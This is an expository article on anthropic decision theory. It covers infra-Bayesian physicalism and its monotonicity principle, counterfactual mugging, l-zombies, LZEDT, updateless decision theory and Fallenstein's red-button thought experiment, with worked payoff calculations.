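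Kosoy and Appel also define a score for how well a program does by these standards. A program's "physicalist intelligence" is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that a policy drawn at random from some baseline has a loss no higher than the program's own policy. With base-2 logarithms, a program scores 10 if one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well. They expect that programs can reach any finite score, but no program can have an infinite one, so the theory has no obvious equivalent of AIXI.

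### The monotonicity principle

The lamp that ignored the output gave an odd result. We could use the transform to show that a program was certainly running, but never that one certainly wasn't. Kosoy's explanation is that any description of the world might leave out detail. However detailed physics becomes, it could still leave out something smaller, such as a tiny machine inside the lamp that runs the program.

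Planning for the worst case limits what the agent can care about. If it would prefer a program not to run, the worst case is always that the program is running, and nothing the agent does can change that. Its loss therefore has to follow what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which running more programs never makes things worse.

Kosoy illustrates the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room or being in a green room. Suppose it likes red rooms and finds green rooms worse than not existing. It might want to assign the losses in the second column below. Kosoy and Appel prove that the agent will act as if each row's loss were the highest loss in any row where at least the same programs run. The third column gives the result for our figures.

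| What the universe runs | Loss the agent would like to assign | Loss it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| neither experience | 5 | 9 |
| the red room only | 1 | 5 |
| the green room only | 9 | 9 |
| both | 5 | 5 |

The agent hates the green room but is now indifferent between being in it and not existing. It also prefers having both experiences to having neither, although it wanted to rank these two outcomes equally.

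For a selfish agent of this kind, death is always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself is never bad, however miserable the copy is. If it has several copies, its loss depends on the one that is best off. For an unselfish agent, nothing is worse than the destruction of everything it cares about, and adding a separate world never does harm, even if that world contains only suffering. Most people disagree, because they can imagine lives and worlds that would be worse than nothing.

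Kosoy and Appel suggested several responses. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so. Something may be wrong with the theory. An agent that has never died can't be certain what death is like, so someone who seems to prefer death to suffering may expect something better than the worst case. Or perhaps we should accept the principle and its odd consequences. Uncertainty about what death is like could explain some preferences about one's own death, but someone can object to creating a world full of suffering without any view about an afterlife.

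They argued that the principle might do little damage in practice. An AI that adopted a person's preferences, adjusted to fit the principle, would go wrong if it had to choose between the end of everything and something even worse, but by then matters would already have gone badly. It might also create several separate worlds, some of them terrible. It would usually have no reason to, but an AI that served two people, Alice and Bob, might give each of them a world, and Alice's could contain things that Bob would consider atrocities.

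About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy wrote that the strongest objection to it was the apparent conflict between the monotonicity principle and human preferences. Every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered the theory her best guess about naturalised induction.

### Ogren's revision

In April 2025, Ogren published a version without the monotonicity principle and credited Kosoy with the mathematics. This version replaces the bridge transform with a "conservative" one. The new transform starts from the old results and keeps only those in which the universe runs as little as possible. It then adds back whatever is needed to form a proper set, including the results of changing *y* to another member of the same *α*.

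When the lamp shows the output, the conservative transform gives the same result as the old one, because the program has to be running. If the lamp doesn't depend on the output, the old transform returns {0}, {1} and {0, 1} as possible values of *α*, while the conservative transform keeps only {0, 1}, which means the program isn't running. The agent can now prefer that a program not run, and the selfish agent in the last example can act on the losses it wanted to assign. An agent with several copies can also care about all of them, whereas under the old transform it could care only about the luckiest.

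The new hypotheses still have to be consistent about what runs. For example, if one program runs only when a second program outputs 0, and the second has two possible outputs, then the second must be running too. Otherwise nothing physical could determine whether the first one ran.

Ogren notes a drawback, which the lamp that is always dark illustrates. An agent that knows nothing about the output is sure that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the output is 1, the program counts as running, because a known output is always manifest. Learning more should only narrow the possibilities, but here it adds one that the agent had excluded. The old transform didn't have this problem because it never excluded that possibility. The revision in effect assumes that a program isn't running unless something in the hypothesis requires it to be. Kosoy thinks that part of the old principle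 still holds for learning, since an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one isn't.

Both versions lack a theory of learning. Kosoy and Appel hadn't proved any limits on how much an agent loses while it works out which world it is in, and Ogren calls this the biggest remaining gap.

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses the original version to outline an account of quantum theory in terms of computations. As Kosoy described it to Filan, every measurable quantity has a definite value, with the usual quantum probabilities, but the hypothesis leaves the correlations between different quantities unspecified. The agent assumes the worst case, in which the universe runs as few computations as possible, and Kosoy believes this gives the standard predictions with a single world instead of many. Several of the proofs rely on the monotonicity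 principle, so it isn't yet clear how much of the account still holds under Ogren's revision.

### A world that does not run the agent

Kosoy told Filan that an agent can, more or less, "safely ignore" a world that doesn't contain it. The agent doesn't update on its own existence, so the world keeps its prior probability. But nothing in that world depends on what *G* outputs, so it adds the same amount to every policy's expected loss and doesn't affect which policy the agent chooses. Ogren writes that the agent will optimise "mainly for hypotheses in which it has influence".

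Kosoy and Appel's definitions imply an answer to Oesterheld's button problems, though their paper doesn't discuss them. In One Button Per World, suppose that each world has a prior probability of 1/2, that whether to press is the agent's first decision (so there is no earlier history to match), and that the payoffs can be expressed in terms of computations. If agent 2 would do the same thing whatever *G* outputs, world 2 drops out of the calculation and the agent presses. If agent 2 always does what *G* outputs, the state of her button shows *G*'s output, just as the lamp did. World 2 is then running *G*, and pressing has an expected payoff of −24.5.

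Infra-Bayesian physicalism excludes the third case on which Oesterheld's puzzle depended, in which agent 2 reliably acts as you do but isn't an instance of you. If *G*'s output makes a difference of *d* to the probability that agent 2 presses, the probability that world 2 runs *G* is at least *d*. Pressing is worth 1/2 − 25*d*, the same as for an agent who doesn't update on her existence. A physicalist agent never has to decide separately whether agent 2 is an instance. But somebody who thinks that instances must share an inner life as well as outputs will say that the theory answers a different question.

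In One Button Per Agent, if both agents run *G* with the same input, the agent chooses one output for both rooms. Pressing loses 49, so she doesn't press. She doesn't need the probability that she is agent 2, and her choice stays the same even if one room's description is ten bits shorter than the other's.

The original theory also limits what the −50 can stand for. It can represent the loss when the button destroys something good, but if the button only starts a computation full of suffering, the monotonicity principle prevents the agent from counting that as a loss. Ogren's version allows her to count it as one.

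Kosoy doesn't explain her "more or less", but the worst-case rule creates at least one exception. Suppose world 1 has a loss of 0 if the agent presses the button and 1 if the agent doesn't, while world 2 doesn't run *G* and has a loss of 10 either way. If each world has a probability of 1/2, the expected loss is 5 with pressing and 5.5 without, so the agent presses. But if a single hypothesis covers both worlds and assigns them no probabilities, the worst case is always world 2, with a loss of 10. The agent then has no reason to press, even though pressing could reduce the loss and couldn't increase it.

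## A coin tossed before the agent existed

Kosoy and Appel's agent keeps every world at its prior probability, even a world that doesn't run the agent's program. People who defend this sort of policy usually start from the thought experiment in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A being called Omega, which never lies and can predict what people will do, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin and that the coin landed tails. It then asks you for 100 dollars. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you 10,000 dollars, but only if it had predicted that you would pay the 100 on tails.

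Paying looks absurd, because the coin has already landed and you will get nothing for your money. Before the toss, being someone who pays was an excellent deal:

$$\tfrac12\cdot 10{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot 100 = 4{,}950$$

Someone who would refuse gets nothing either way. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit 1,000 dollars if you refused, but Omega appears only after the toss. Nesov also specifies that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of a quantum universe, so you can't assume that another version of you received the 10,000 dollars.

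CDT and EDT agents both refuse Omega, although LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that both would have agreed to the deal if asked beforehand. Once the agent has seen tails, she gives heads a probability of zero, so the 10,000 dollars no longer affects her calculation.

A commenter on Nesov's post offered a more ordinary version. A lottery company comes to your street with its last two tickets, which cost 100 dollars each. One will win 10,000 dollars. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Another commenter thought you still owe Bob his 100 dollars, and many people would agree. But Bob is a friend who may do you other favours, whereas you will never see Omega again.

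An agent who refuses to pay can blame the situation. She would have bound herself to pay if she could have done so in advance, and it seems harsh to fault her decision rule because she never had the chance. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defended standard decision theory this way for a different set of cases. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this excuse has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and that we should reject it.

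### A biased coin and a green sky

Benja Fallenstein, another researcher in decision theory, proposed a version with higher stakes. Omega's coin has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. The coin has landed heads, and Omega asks whether you would like it to (A) build a benevolent superintelligence or (B) destroy humanity. Before the toss, Omega predicted what you would say on hearing "heads". On tails, it would have built the superintelligence if it had predicted (B) and destroyed humanity if it had predicted (A).

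| You would choose | Heads (0.001) | Tails (0.999) | Chance that humanity survives, before the toss | Chance after hearing "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | survives | destroyed | 0.001 | 1 |
| (B) | destroyed | survives | 0.999 | 0 |

An agent who updates on what Omega tells her considers only the last column, where (A) saves everyone and (B) kills everyone. If she had expected to face this choice, she would have wanted to make herself someone who picks (B).

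In 2010 Fallenstein thought this was a good reason to pick (B), and the only one. An agent who always does what looks best at the moment can lose money for nothing. Suppose it costs a dollar to enter Nesov's game. She pays the dollar before the toss, because the game seems worth 4,950, and then refuses to hand over the 100 when the coin lands tails. Omega foresaw the refusal, so she would have won nothing on heads either. If she also foresees her refusal, she can save the dollar by staying out, but she still misses out on the game.

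However, this reasoning only applies to an agent who was once uncertain about the coin. Suppose Omega tossed it a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on tails. After a million years under a green sky, nobody would have your memories, so you would never have lived. You and everybody else have seen a blue sky all your lives, so neither you nor anyone who might have made a promise for you ever had a reason to prepare for tails. Fallenstein concluded in 2010 that you should choose (A). By the same reasoning, somebody programming a machine to face Omega should make it choose (B) only if she doesn't yet have evidence about how the coin landed.

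This argument has a gap. You always knew the sky was blue, but until Omega explained the game, you didn't know what a blue sky had to do with a coin. For all you knew, Omega could have linked blue to tails and green to heads. You could have committed yourself early in life to choosing as you would have wanted before you learned of any such link. If both links were equally likely, a blue sky was no evidence about the coin, and tails still had a probability of 0.999. If you and your green-sky counterpart would choose alike, (B) then gives humanity a 0.999 chance and (A) gives it 0.001, as in the original game.

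But someone who knows that the sky is blue, and can set a separate rule for each colour, would do better to choose (A) under a blue sky and (B) under a green one. As far as she can tell, this guarantees that humanity survives. So a commitment that also covers logical facts, such as what a blue sky implies, can give an agent a reason to choose (B), but only if she can't separate her own choice from her counterpart's.

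### Minds that nobody runs

Fallenstein later came to accept (B) for a different reason, which involves l-zombies, or logical zombies. An l-zombie is a person who could have existed but doesn't. There is a program that would compute all her thoughts, including "I think, therefore I am", if anybody ran it, but nobody ever does. The name plays on the zombies of philosophy, which have ordinary human bodies and behaviour but no experiences. Fallenstein doubted that there are any l-zombies, since the universe may be large enough to contain every possible human brain somewhere, but didn't think we could be certain.

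Suppose the universe is too small to run most possible minds, so that most of them are l-zombies. An l-zombie's program includes the same step you would use to rule out being one, "I have experiences, so I can't be an l-zombie." If you aren't allowed to rely on that step, you have to conclude that you are almost certainly an l-zombie, because l-zombies far outnumber real people. Your knowledge of physics doesn't help either, since some unrun program includes false memories of having learned it.

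Fallenstein found this impossible to accept, and defended "I think, therefore I am" by considering what happens if every mind follows it. Real people correctly conclude that they exist. L-zombies wrongly conclude the same, but nobody experiences their mistakes, which do no harm as long as the l-zombies' choices don't affect anything real.

In Omega's game, an l-zombie's choices do affect something real. If the coin landed tails a million years ago, the sky is green and you are an l-zombie, but Omega still acts on what you would choose if you heard "heads" under a blue sky. Your program would conclude that it exists, that the coin must therefore have landed heads, and that (A) is best. Omega would then destroy humanity. Fallenstein argues that your mind should choose (B) because, as a mathematical process, it is the same in both worlds, has no evidence about which of them is real, and decides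 humanity's fate in both.

Anyone alive to announce (B) has just doomed humanity. Fallenstein thought she should choose (B) anyway and grieve, because the only person who would feel cheerful about it lives in the world where it was a disaster. On this view, you should update on your existence when you form beliefs about the world, but not when you choose.

### Predicting a mind without running it

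Several people who discussed l-zombies with Fallenstein objected that an unrun program doesn't conclude anything. A calculator that nobody switches on will never display the sum of 6 and 9, however sure we are that it works. Anyone who actually thinks "I am not an l-zombie" is therefore right. We get mistaken l-zombies only if we imagine running the program and then judge its thoughts by the facts of a world where nobody runs it.

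This is a good defence of updating as a way to form beliefs, and it is simpler than Fallenstein's. But it doesn't help with Omega's game, because Omega needs only a fact about what a program would output. There may be such a fact even if nobody runs the program, just as pi has a googolth digit although nobody has calculated it.

Another objection is that Omega might not be able to discover what a program would output without running it. If a piece of software reads JavaScript code, works out what the code would output if somebody ran it, and displays the result, then it is a JavaScript interpreter, even if its owner says he doesn't have one. If Omega's prediction works like this, it contains an instance of you, and you aren't an l-zombie even if the coin landed tails.

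An agent in that position can update on her existence and still choose (B). Omega predicts before the toss, so the heads world contains two instances who hear "heads", one real and one in the prediction, while the tails world contains only the one in the prediction. If she keeps the worlds at their prior probabilities, the probability of tails is 0.999. If she weights each world by its number of instances, it is about 0.998. So a CDT agent who cares about humanity chooses (B), for the same reason that she takes one box when she thinks she may be the predictor's simulation.

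Some predictions can be made without a simulation. If a program has turned 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200, we can guess, without seeing its code, that it would turn 10,000 into 20,000. Mathematicians can prove that certain programs will never stop without running them. Omega could predict many people's answers from what they have written about games like this one.

A rough prediction would be enough. Suppose Omega always makes a prediction and is right with probability *p*. An agent who would choose (B) gives humanity a chance of 0.999*p*, and one who would choose (A) gives it 0.001 + 0.999(1 − *p*). Choosing (B) is better if *p* is above about 0.5005. However, it is harder to see how Omega could predict even roughly in the green-sky game. If the coin landed tails, you never lived or wrote anything, so Omega has to work from a description of your mind. The more closely it studies that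 description, the more its prediction resembles running your mind.

Stuart Armstrong thinks the choice shouldn't depend on whether Omega runs simulations or merely predicts. But an agent who updates on her existence chooses (B) if she thinks Omega runs simulations and (A) if she thinks it predicts without them, even though the payoffs and the accuracy are the same. Humanity's survival would then depend on her opinion of how Omega makes its predictions.

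The number of simulations can mislead her too. Suppose Omega asks for 101 dollars on one side of a fair coin and pays only 100 on the other. Being a payer then loses 50 cents a game on average. But suppose Omega makes its prediction by running two simulations, and does so only on the side where it might have to pay. An agent who weights worlds by their instances thinks that she is one of the simulations with probability 2/3. If she treats her choice as settling what both simulations do, she values paying at

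$$\tfrac23\cdot 100-\tfrac13\cdot 101 = 33$$

dollars, so she pays. An updateless agent refuses, however many simulations Omega runs.

### LZEDT

Oesterheld borrowed the l-zombie for a different purpose. He wanted a decision theory that never has to decide which physical processes are instances of the agent. His proposal, LZEDT, adds an imaginary l-zombie to every world model. The l-zombie stands for the agent but has no causal connection to anything in that world. The agent then decides as if she were certain that she was the l-zombie. If *z* is the l-zombie's act, we can write the rule as

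$$\max_a \sum_w P(w\mid z=a)\,U(w)$$

The observation *o* no longer appears in the formula because the l-zombie observes *o* in every world model, so *o* can't rule any of them out. The agent learns what her choice would mean only through correlation, by asking which worlds become more likely if the l-zombie does *a*. Worlds without agents don't affect the comparison, as with Kosoy and Appel's agent. Oesterheld stresses that the l-zombie is a useful fiction. LZEDT doesn't imply that l-zombies exist or that you might be one.

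In One Button Per Agent, both agents tend to do what the l-zombie does, so LZEDT leaves the button alone, as ordinary EDT does. LZEDT also pays in counterfactual mugging. The theory's drawback is that it leaves the button alone in One Button Per World too, even if world 2 obviously contains no instance of the agent.

Most updateless agents don't go this far. An EDT agent who expects to meet Omega has good reason to rewrite herself into an agent who pays. Oesterheld calls this new agent "son of EDT". But she already exists when she rewrites herself, so she has no reason to prepare for worlds that never contained her. The table shows what each agent does, assuming the rewriting came before the toss in Nesov's game and did not cover logical facts.

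| | Nesov's game | Green sky | One Button Per World, if agent 2 is not an instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | refuses | chooses (A) | presses |
| EDT after rewriting itself | pays | chooses (A) | presses |
| LZEDT | pays | chooses (B) | doesn't press |

Fallenstein's argument supports LZEDT's answer about the green sky more clearly than its answer about the button. If world 2 is actual, agent 1 is an l-zombie there. Her program would reason that she exists, so world 2 is not actual, so pressing is safe. Agent 2 reasons in the same way, presses and loses 50. In the green-sky game, too, an l-zombie's mistake goes with a real disaster. But there Omega examines the l-zombie's program and acts on what it finds, whereas nobody in world 2 has looked at agent 1's program. Agent 2 makes her own mistake and merely happens to think like agent 1. For an evidential theory, that similarity is enough to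 count agent 2's loss against pressing. Somebody who accepts Fallenstein's argument because Omega consults the program could choose (B) and still press the button.

The same method doesn't work for CDT. An l-zombie has no physical influence on anything, so if a CDT agent decided as if she were one, every act would have the same expected utility. A causal theorist could broaden the idea of causation so that the l-zombie "logically causes" the choices of its physical instances. Oesterheld's impression in 2017 was that most people at MIRI preferred such a theory. But the theorist would then have to know which physical processes are instances of the l-zombie, or explain logical causation in a way that doesn't depend on knowing this.

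Oesterheld was unsure about his own theory. It avoids the problem of bridges, but he admitted that one could see it as just a very bad bridge, since it connects the agent to a fiction instead of to the things that really run her program. It also inherits EDT's weaknesses, including the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent who is certain she will take a five-dollar note has no sensible way to work out what would happen if she took a ten.

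### Dai's updateless decision theory

Dai replied under Oesterheld's post that his own theory had already solved the problem in this way. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm *S* receives an input *X*, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output *Y*. A possible world is a program that calls *S* at some point. If *S* returns *Y* for *X*, every program that calls *S* with *X* receives *Y*. The output of *S* also affects how programs run if they call another routine whose outputs are logically related to those of *S*.

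The algorithm has preferences about how a list of such programs runs. Let *E* be one complete way for all of them to run. For each possible output *Y*, the algorithm forms probabilities *P_Y*(*E*) and then returns

$$Y^{*}=\arg\max_Y\sum_E P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

Dai's rule does not use Bayesian updating. If a program never calls *S* with *X*, and its run doesn't depend on *S*'s output in any other way, the algorithm can ignore that program without having to give it a probability of zero.

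Dai wrote counterfactual mugging as a short program. The agent starts with 100 dollars. On one side of the coin, the program calls *S* and takes the money if *S* returns "give". On the other, it calls Omega's prediction of *S* and adds 10,000 dollars if the prediction is "give". If Omega is reliable, returning "give" leaves the agent with nothing or 10,100 dollars, an average of 5,050, while refusing leaves her with 100 either way. Giving therefore yields 4,950 dollars more on average, which matches Nesov's figure.

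The algorithm can still learn. In another of Dai's examples, somebody draws balls one at a time from an urn with five red and five white, and the algorithm is scored on how accurately it predicts the probability that the next ball is red. The best policy is to return the number of red balls left divided by the total number left, so after one red ball it returns 4/9. A Bayesian would give the same answer, but this algorithm finds it by searching for the policy with the highest average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out.

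Dai told Oesterheld that he had always meant his theory as a version of EDT in which the "act" is the fact that this source code implements this policy. He thought LZEDT looked more complicated and couldn't see what additional problems it solved. Oesterheld largely agreed that the two theories were similar, but listed some differences. Dai's theory relies on a "mathematical intuition" that nobody has specified, while LZEDT should be easier to write down. LZEDT doesn't search explicitly over whole policies, and it still updates on mathematical facts. Oesterheld also had a different motive, since people had mostly looked for alternatives to EDT because of problems that he didn't think were serious.

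Dai's theory relies heavily on a part it doesn't specify, the algorithm's mathematical intuition. Physics doesn't label any process as a call to *S*, so this intuition has to judge how much a world's history depends on *S*'s output. That replaces a yes-or-no question about instances with a question about dependence, which may be easier but still needs an answer. Dai himself listed two open problems: how to reason about mathematical facts one hasn't worked out, and how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

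### Held to an old prior

An updateless agent's choices depend on the probabilities she started with. Suppose Omega asks her for another 100 dollars every week because of the same old toss. She pays every time, which comes to 52,000 dollars after ten years. She also keeps paying if Omega uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin, as long as her prior treated the digit as uncertain. By then she may have worked out the digit herself, in which case she is paying for the sake of a world that contradicts arithmetic.

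Another difficulty comes from a being called No-mega, which a commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented. It gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. Let *p* be the prior probability of meeting No-mega, with Omega as the only alternative. Paying Omega is the better policy if

$$4{,}950\,(1-p) > 10{,}000\,p$$

which means that *p* has to be below about 33%. An ordinary agent who has met Omega can forget about No-mega, but an updateless agent can't, because her policy for meeting Omega also determines what she gets in the worlds where No-mega comes instead. Defenders reply that there might equally be a being that rewards people who would have paid, so the two cancel out. That is reasonable if her prior treats them equally, but if it happens to favour No-mega, nothing she sees will correct it.

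Supporters of updatelessness deny that updateless agents refuse to learn. As with the urn, an updateless agent responds to new information as her earlier self would have thought best. But the earlier self decides which information to respond to, and may decide badly. Two updateless agents with different priors could also settle on incompatible demands before they meet, each having decided in advance to ignore whatever the other did. No rule for avoiding this works for every prior.

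The usual answer to these worries is that an updating agent would rewrite herself to stop updating as soon as she expected to meet Omega. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski studies several versions of updateless decision theory to see which properties an agent would keep if it could modify itself. The self-modification argument is a serious one for paying in Nesov's game if the coin hasn't been tossed yet. It doesn't support choosing (B) under a blue sky, because an agent who already knows how the coin landed, and what that means, has no reason to rewrite herself.

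People often use a symmetric version of the game to argue for caring about worlds that aren't actual, but it is an argument against CDT only. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks for 100 dollars and then pays 10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. Agents who pay always end up 9,900 dollars ahead, and agents who refuse always get nothing. An EDT agent who sees heads treats her payment as good evidence that she would have paid on tails, so she pays without caring about the tails world.

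*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) objects to choosing beliefs by how well they work with a decision theory. It argues that two common rules for updating on one's existence have independent support as rules for belief, whatever trouble they cause when an EDT agent uses them. Fallenstein defends "I think, therefore I am" on the grounds that holding the belief does no harm, so that defence is open to the same objection.

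*Doubts about Updatelessness* considers how Omega would run the game with a digit of pi. To find out what the agent would do if the digit were 0 when it is really 1, Omega must imagine her in a world where mathematics is different. A good reasoner might calculate the digit by many routes, and Omega would have to falsify all of them. If it misses one, the imagined agent still knows that the digit is 1, realises that she is in Omega's hypothetical, and agrees to pay because she loses no real money there. Another agent, whose calculations are easier to falsify, believes the false digit and refuses. Omega then rewards the first agent but not the second, although they might behave identically in every real situation. *Doubts about Updatelessness* calls this an unfair problem. Omega has in effect tampered with the agent's prior, and she can't be expected to have a policy that works however someone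 alters her beliefs.

It also gives a rule for how much an agent should update. Suppose Omega will use a random bit, paying her 2 dollars on a 1 if she would give up 1 dollar on a 0. She may first look at another bit, which matches Omega's bit three times in four. If she always pays, she gains 50 cents on average. If she looks, and pays only when the first bit is a 1, she gains

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac34\cdot 2-\tfrac14\cdot 1\right)=0.625$$

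dollars. But this works only if Omega keeps the first bit as it really was when it imagines the other outcome. If Omega would change that bit too, she should choose her policy before looking. So an agent should update on everything that the predictor holds fixed, and choose her policy in advance for the rest.

In the green-sky game, Omega's alternative changes the colour of the sky and removes the agent. Under this rule, she shouldn't update on the sky's colour or her own existence, so she chooses (B). One Button Per World has no predictor to penalise her for updating on her existence, so she presses if agent 2 is not an instance.

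## Choices that affect whether the chooser exists

The agent's choices in Nesov's game and the green-sky case could not change what she observed. Fallenstein also described a case in which an agent's choice affects whether anyone is in her position to make it.

In a thought experiment by Fallenstein, Omega wakes you and says that it abducted you and some friends in 2014 and that the year is now 2100. It hands you a box with a red button. Pressing the button costs you one dollar and does nothing else. (The original penalty was far worse, but Fallenstein later agreed that a dollar would have made the point.) Omega gives you the button only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press it, or if humanity has wiped itself out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. Otherwise, Omega would still have woken you, but without giving you the button.

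You are alive in 2100 whatever you would choose. But your choice affects which worlds contain a version of you holding the button, and only those worlds contain an instance of you with your present observations. Fallenstein thinks you clearly shouldn't press the button, because humanity's fate doesn't depend on your choice and pressing only loses you a dollar. Yet an agent who updates on her existence in the most straightforward way presses it and thinks she has good reason to.

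### Three rules for the button

Fallenstein compared three decision rules. Let *w* be a possible world, specified here by whether humanity flourished and whether Omega's prediction is right. Since *w* doesn't include the agent's act, the utility *U*(*w*, *π*) also depends on her policy *π*. Let *m*(*w*, *π*) be 1 if an agent with policy *π* would be holding the button in *w*, and 0 if she wouldn't.

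Simple updateless decision theory (SUDT) ignores *m* and uses the prior probabilities:

$$\max_\pi \sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi)$$

Naive Bayesian decision theory (NBDT) keeps only the worlds in which she has the button, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one:

$$\max_\pi \frac{\sum_w P(w)\,m(w,\pi)\,U(w,\pi)}{\sum_w P(w)\,m(w,\pi)}$$

Pseudo-Bayesian decision theory (PBDT) leaves out the rescaling:

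$$\max_\pi \sum_w P(w)\,m(w,\pi)\,U(w,\pi)$$

Suppose that humanity had an even chance of flourishing or going extinct, and that you value flourishing at a million dollars and extinction at zero. Omega's predictions are wrong one time in a hundred. If you would press, you get the button in a flourishing world with probability 0.495 and in a dead one with probability 0.005. If you wouldn't press, these two probabilities swap.

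| Rule | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUDT | 499,999.50 | 500,000 | don't press |
| NBDT | 989,999 | 10,000 | press |
| PBDT | 494,999.50 | 5,000 | press |

Under SUDT, humanity's chance of flourishing is 1/2 whether or not the agent would press the button. An agent who would press gets the button half the time, so her policy costs her 50 cents on average. An NBDT agent considers only people who have the button. Among them, 99% of those who press live in a flourishing world, compared with 1% of those who don't, so she treats pressing as worth almost a million dollars.

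Imagine 400 planets like ours, each with one person for Omega to wake. Half of these people would press and half would not, and half of the planets in each group have flourished.

| Policy | Planets | Planets that flourished | People who get the button | Of these, on flourishing planets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | 200 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| don't press | 200 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

Across all the planets, people who would press the button are no more likely than others to live on a flourishing planet. The correlation appears only among the people to whom Omega gives a button. An agent who looks only at them mistakes a result of Omega's selection for a pattern that holds for everyone.

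EDT gives the same advice as NBDT here, because its formula also depends on what the act and the observation together indicate about the world. A CDT agent can update on having the button and still not press. If she gives flourishing a probability *q*, she expects *q* million dollars if she doesn't press and a dollar less if she does. So updating leads to the mistake of pressing only if the agent also treats her act as evidence about something it can't cause. Fallenstein concluded more broadly that trying to update is hopeless and that agents should use SUDT. CDT avoids the mistake here, but a CDT agent refuses to pay in Nesov's game, so combining updating with CDT won't satisfy anyone who wants to pay there.

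### The value of not existing

Fallenstein considered whether a form of updating other than NBDT's might work better. In one version, the agent discards a world only if she would be absent from it under every policy. In the button case she would be present in each world under one policy or the other, so she keeps all of them and doesn't press. Fallenstein found this rule ad hoc because it depends on which acts are on the agent's list. Adding an act she would never choose could bring back a world she had discarded.

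PBDT has a clearer rationale. A PBDT agent accepts that a world without her might be actual but doesn't care what happens there. If her policy doesn't affect whether she exists, the denominator of the NBDT formula is the same for every policy, so the two rules recommend the same act. They also agree in the button case. Under each policy, the probability that she ends up holding the button is 1/2, so every PBDT value is half the corresponding NBDT value. She knows that she can't save humanity, but she presses the button because she would rather be the version of herself who exists in a flourishing world.

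Another problem is that PBDT needs a value for not existing. In ordinary decision theory, we can add the same number to every utility without changing any choice. But PBDT assigns a fixed zero to every world without the agent, so adding the same number to the other utilities can change which choice is best under PBDT.

In Fallenstein's example, Omega creates an agent only if it predicts that the agent will press a certain button. Suppose the world is worth 5 with the agent in it and 8 without. A PBDT agent compares 5 with zero and presses. If we subtract 10 from every utility, the world is worth −5 with the agent and −2 without. The agent now compares −5 with zero and doesn't press, although the worlds are the same as before. An SUDT agent doesn't press in either case, because the world is better without the agent. If Omega is never wrong, NBDT can't assign a value to not pressing, because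 it would have to divide zero by zero.

The same thing can happen in the red-button case. With even priors, the added number cancels out. But suppose humanity had only a 10% chance of flourishing. On the original scale, a PBDT agent values pressing at about 99,000 and not pressing at 1,000. If we add a million to every utility, the values become about 207,000 and 893,000, so she doesn't press the button. Fallenstein could understand a value for not existing as part of what somebody cares about, but found nothing corresponding to it in the idea of updating on evidence.

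### Caring less about worlds without oneself

An agent might not care about worlds she isn't in. A commenter on Fallenstein's *SUDT*, the post that introduced the updateless rule, proposed preferences that assign different utilities to good and bad outcomes in the agent's own world, but the same utility to everything elsewhere. With those preferences, even an SUDT agent refuses to sacrifice anything for a world she isn't in. The commenter therefore thought that SUDT settles such cases only if we also rule out selfish preferences, for example by making the agent choose without knowing who she is.

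Fallenstein replied that a decision theory shouldn't tell people what to value. Somebody with these preferences should act on them, and an SUDT agent who had them would press the red button too. But Fallenstein doubted that many people have such preferences, and didn't think that being an l-zombie who could still influence the real world would be a reason to stop caring about it. In the button case, you would also have to be indifferent to a version of yourself who was exactly like you until five seconds ago, when Omega didn't give her a button.

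Dai asked whether there might be a middle position, in which an agent cares less about worlds without her but still cares a little. His test was a version of counterfactual mugging in which she pays 100 dollars on one side of a fair coin and would have received 101 on the other. A fully updateless agent pays, because she gains 50 cents on average. If she instead multiplies the value of whatever happens in a world without her by a weight *k*, between 0 and 1, she pays only if 101*k* is more than 100, so *k* has to be above 99%. In Nesov's original game, where the prize is 10,000 dollars, *k* only has to be above 1%.

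Applied to the red button, this weighting makes pressing better than not pressing by

$$\tfrac12(1-2\varepsilon)(1-k)L-\tfrac12$$

where *ε* is Omega's error rate and *L* is the value of humanity's flourishing. With the figures above, she presses unless *k* is within about a millionth of 1. Caring a little less about worlds without her therefore leads to almost the same mistake as not caring at all, because what is at stake for humanity is so much larger than a dollar.

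Dai suggested another version that does better, in which the agent's concern for others stays updateless while her concern for herself changes with what she observes. She then gives humanity's survival the same probability whichever policy she chooses, so only the dollar is left to weigh, and she doesn't press. She also refuses to pay 100 dollars for the missed chance of 101, if the money is only for herself. However, she needs to be able to divide everything she values into concern for herself and concern for others.

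Dai wanted some room for selfishness because copies of an ordinary selfish person would each favour themselves over the other, while copies of a fully updateless agent would rank outcomes in the same way. In the discussion under Fallenstein's post, a commenter argued that an agent who can rewrite herself would prevent her future copies from becoming selfish, because she wants both of them to pursue whatever she cares about now. Dai wasn't sure she would, since the copies might find ways to cooperate despite their different goals, or she might value being selfish for its own sake.

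### Pressing the button and taking one box

One commenter on the button case thought pressing was right, at least for anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In both cases the agent's act can't cause the outcome she wants but is excellent evidence for it. If she would act on such evidence for a million dollars, it seems inconsistent to ignore it when humanity is at stake.

Another commenter replied by asking what policy you would want to commit to before the story begins. In Newcomb's problem, committing to take one box leads the predictor to put the million in it. Committing to press the red button changes only the circumstances in which Omega gives you the button, and it costs you a dollar when you get it without helping humanity.

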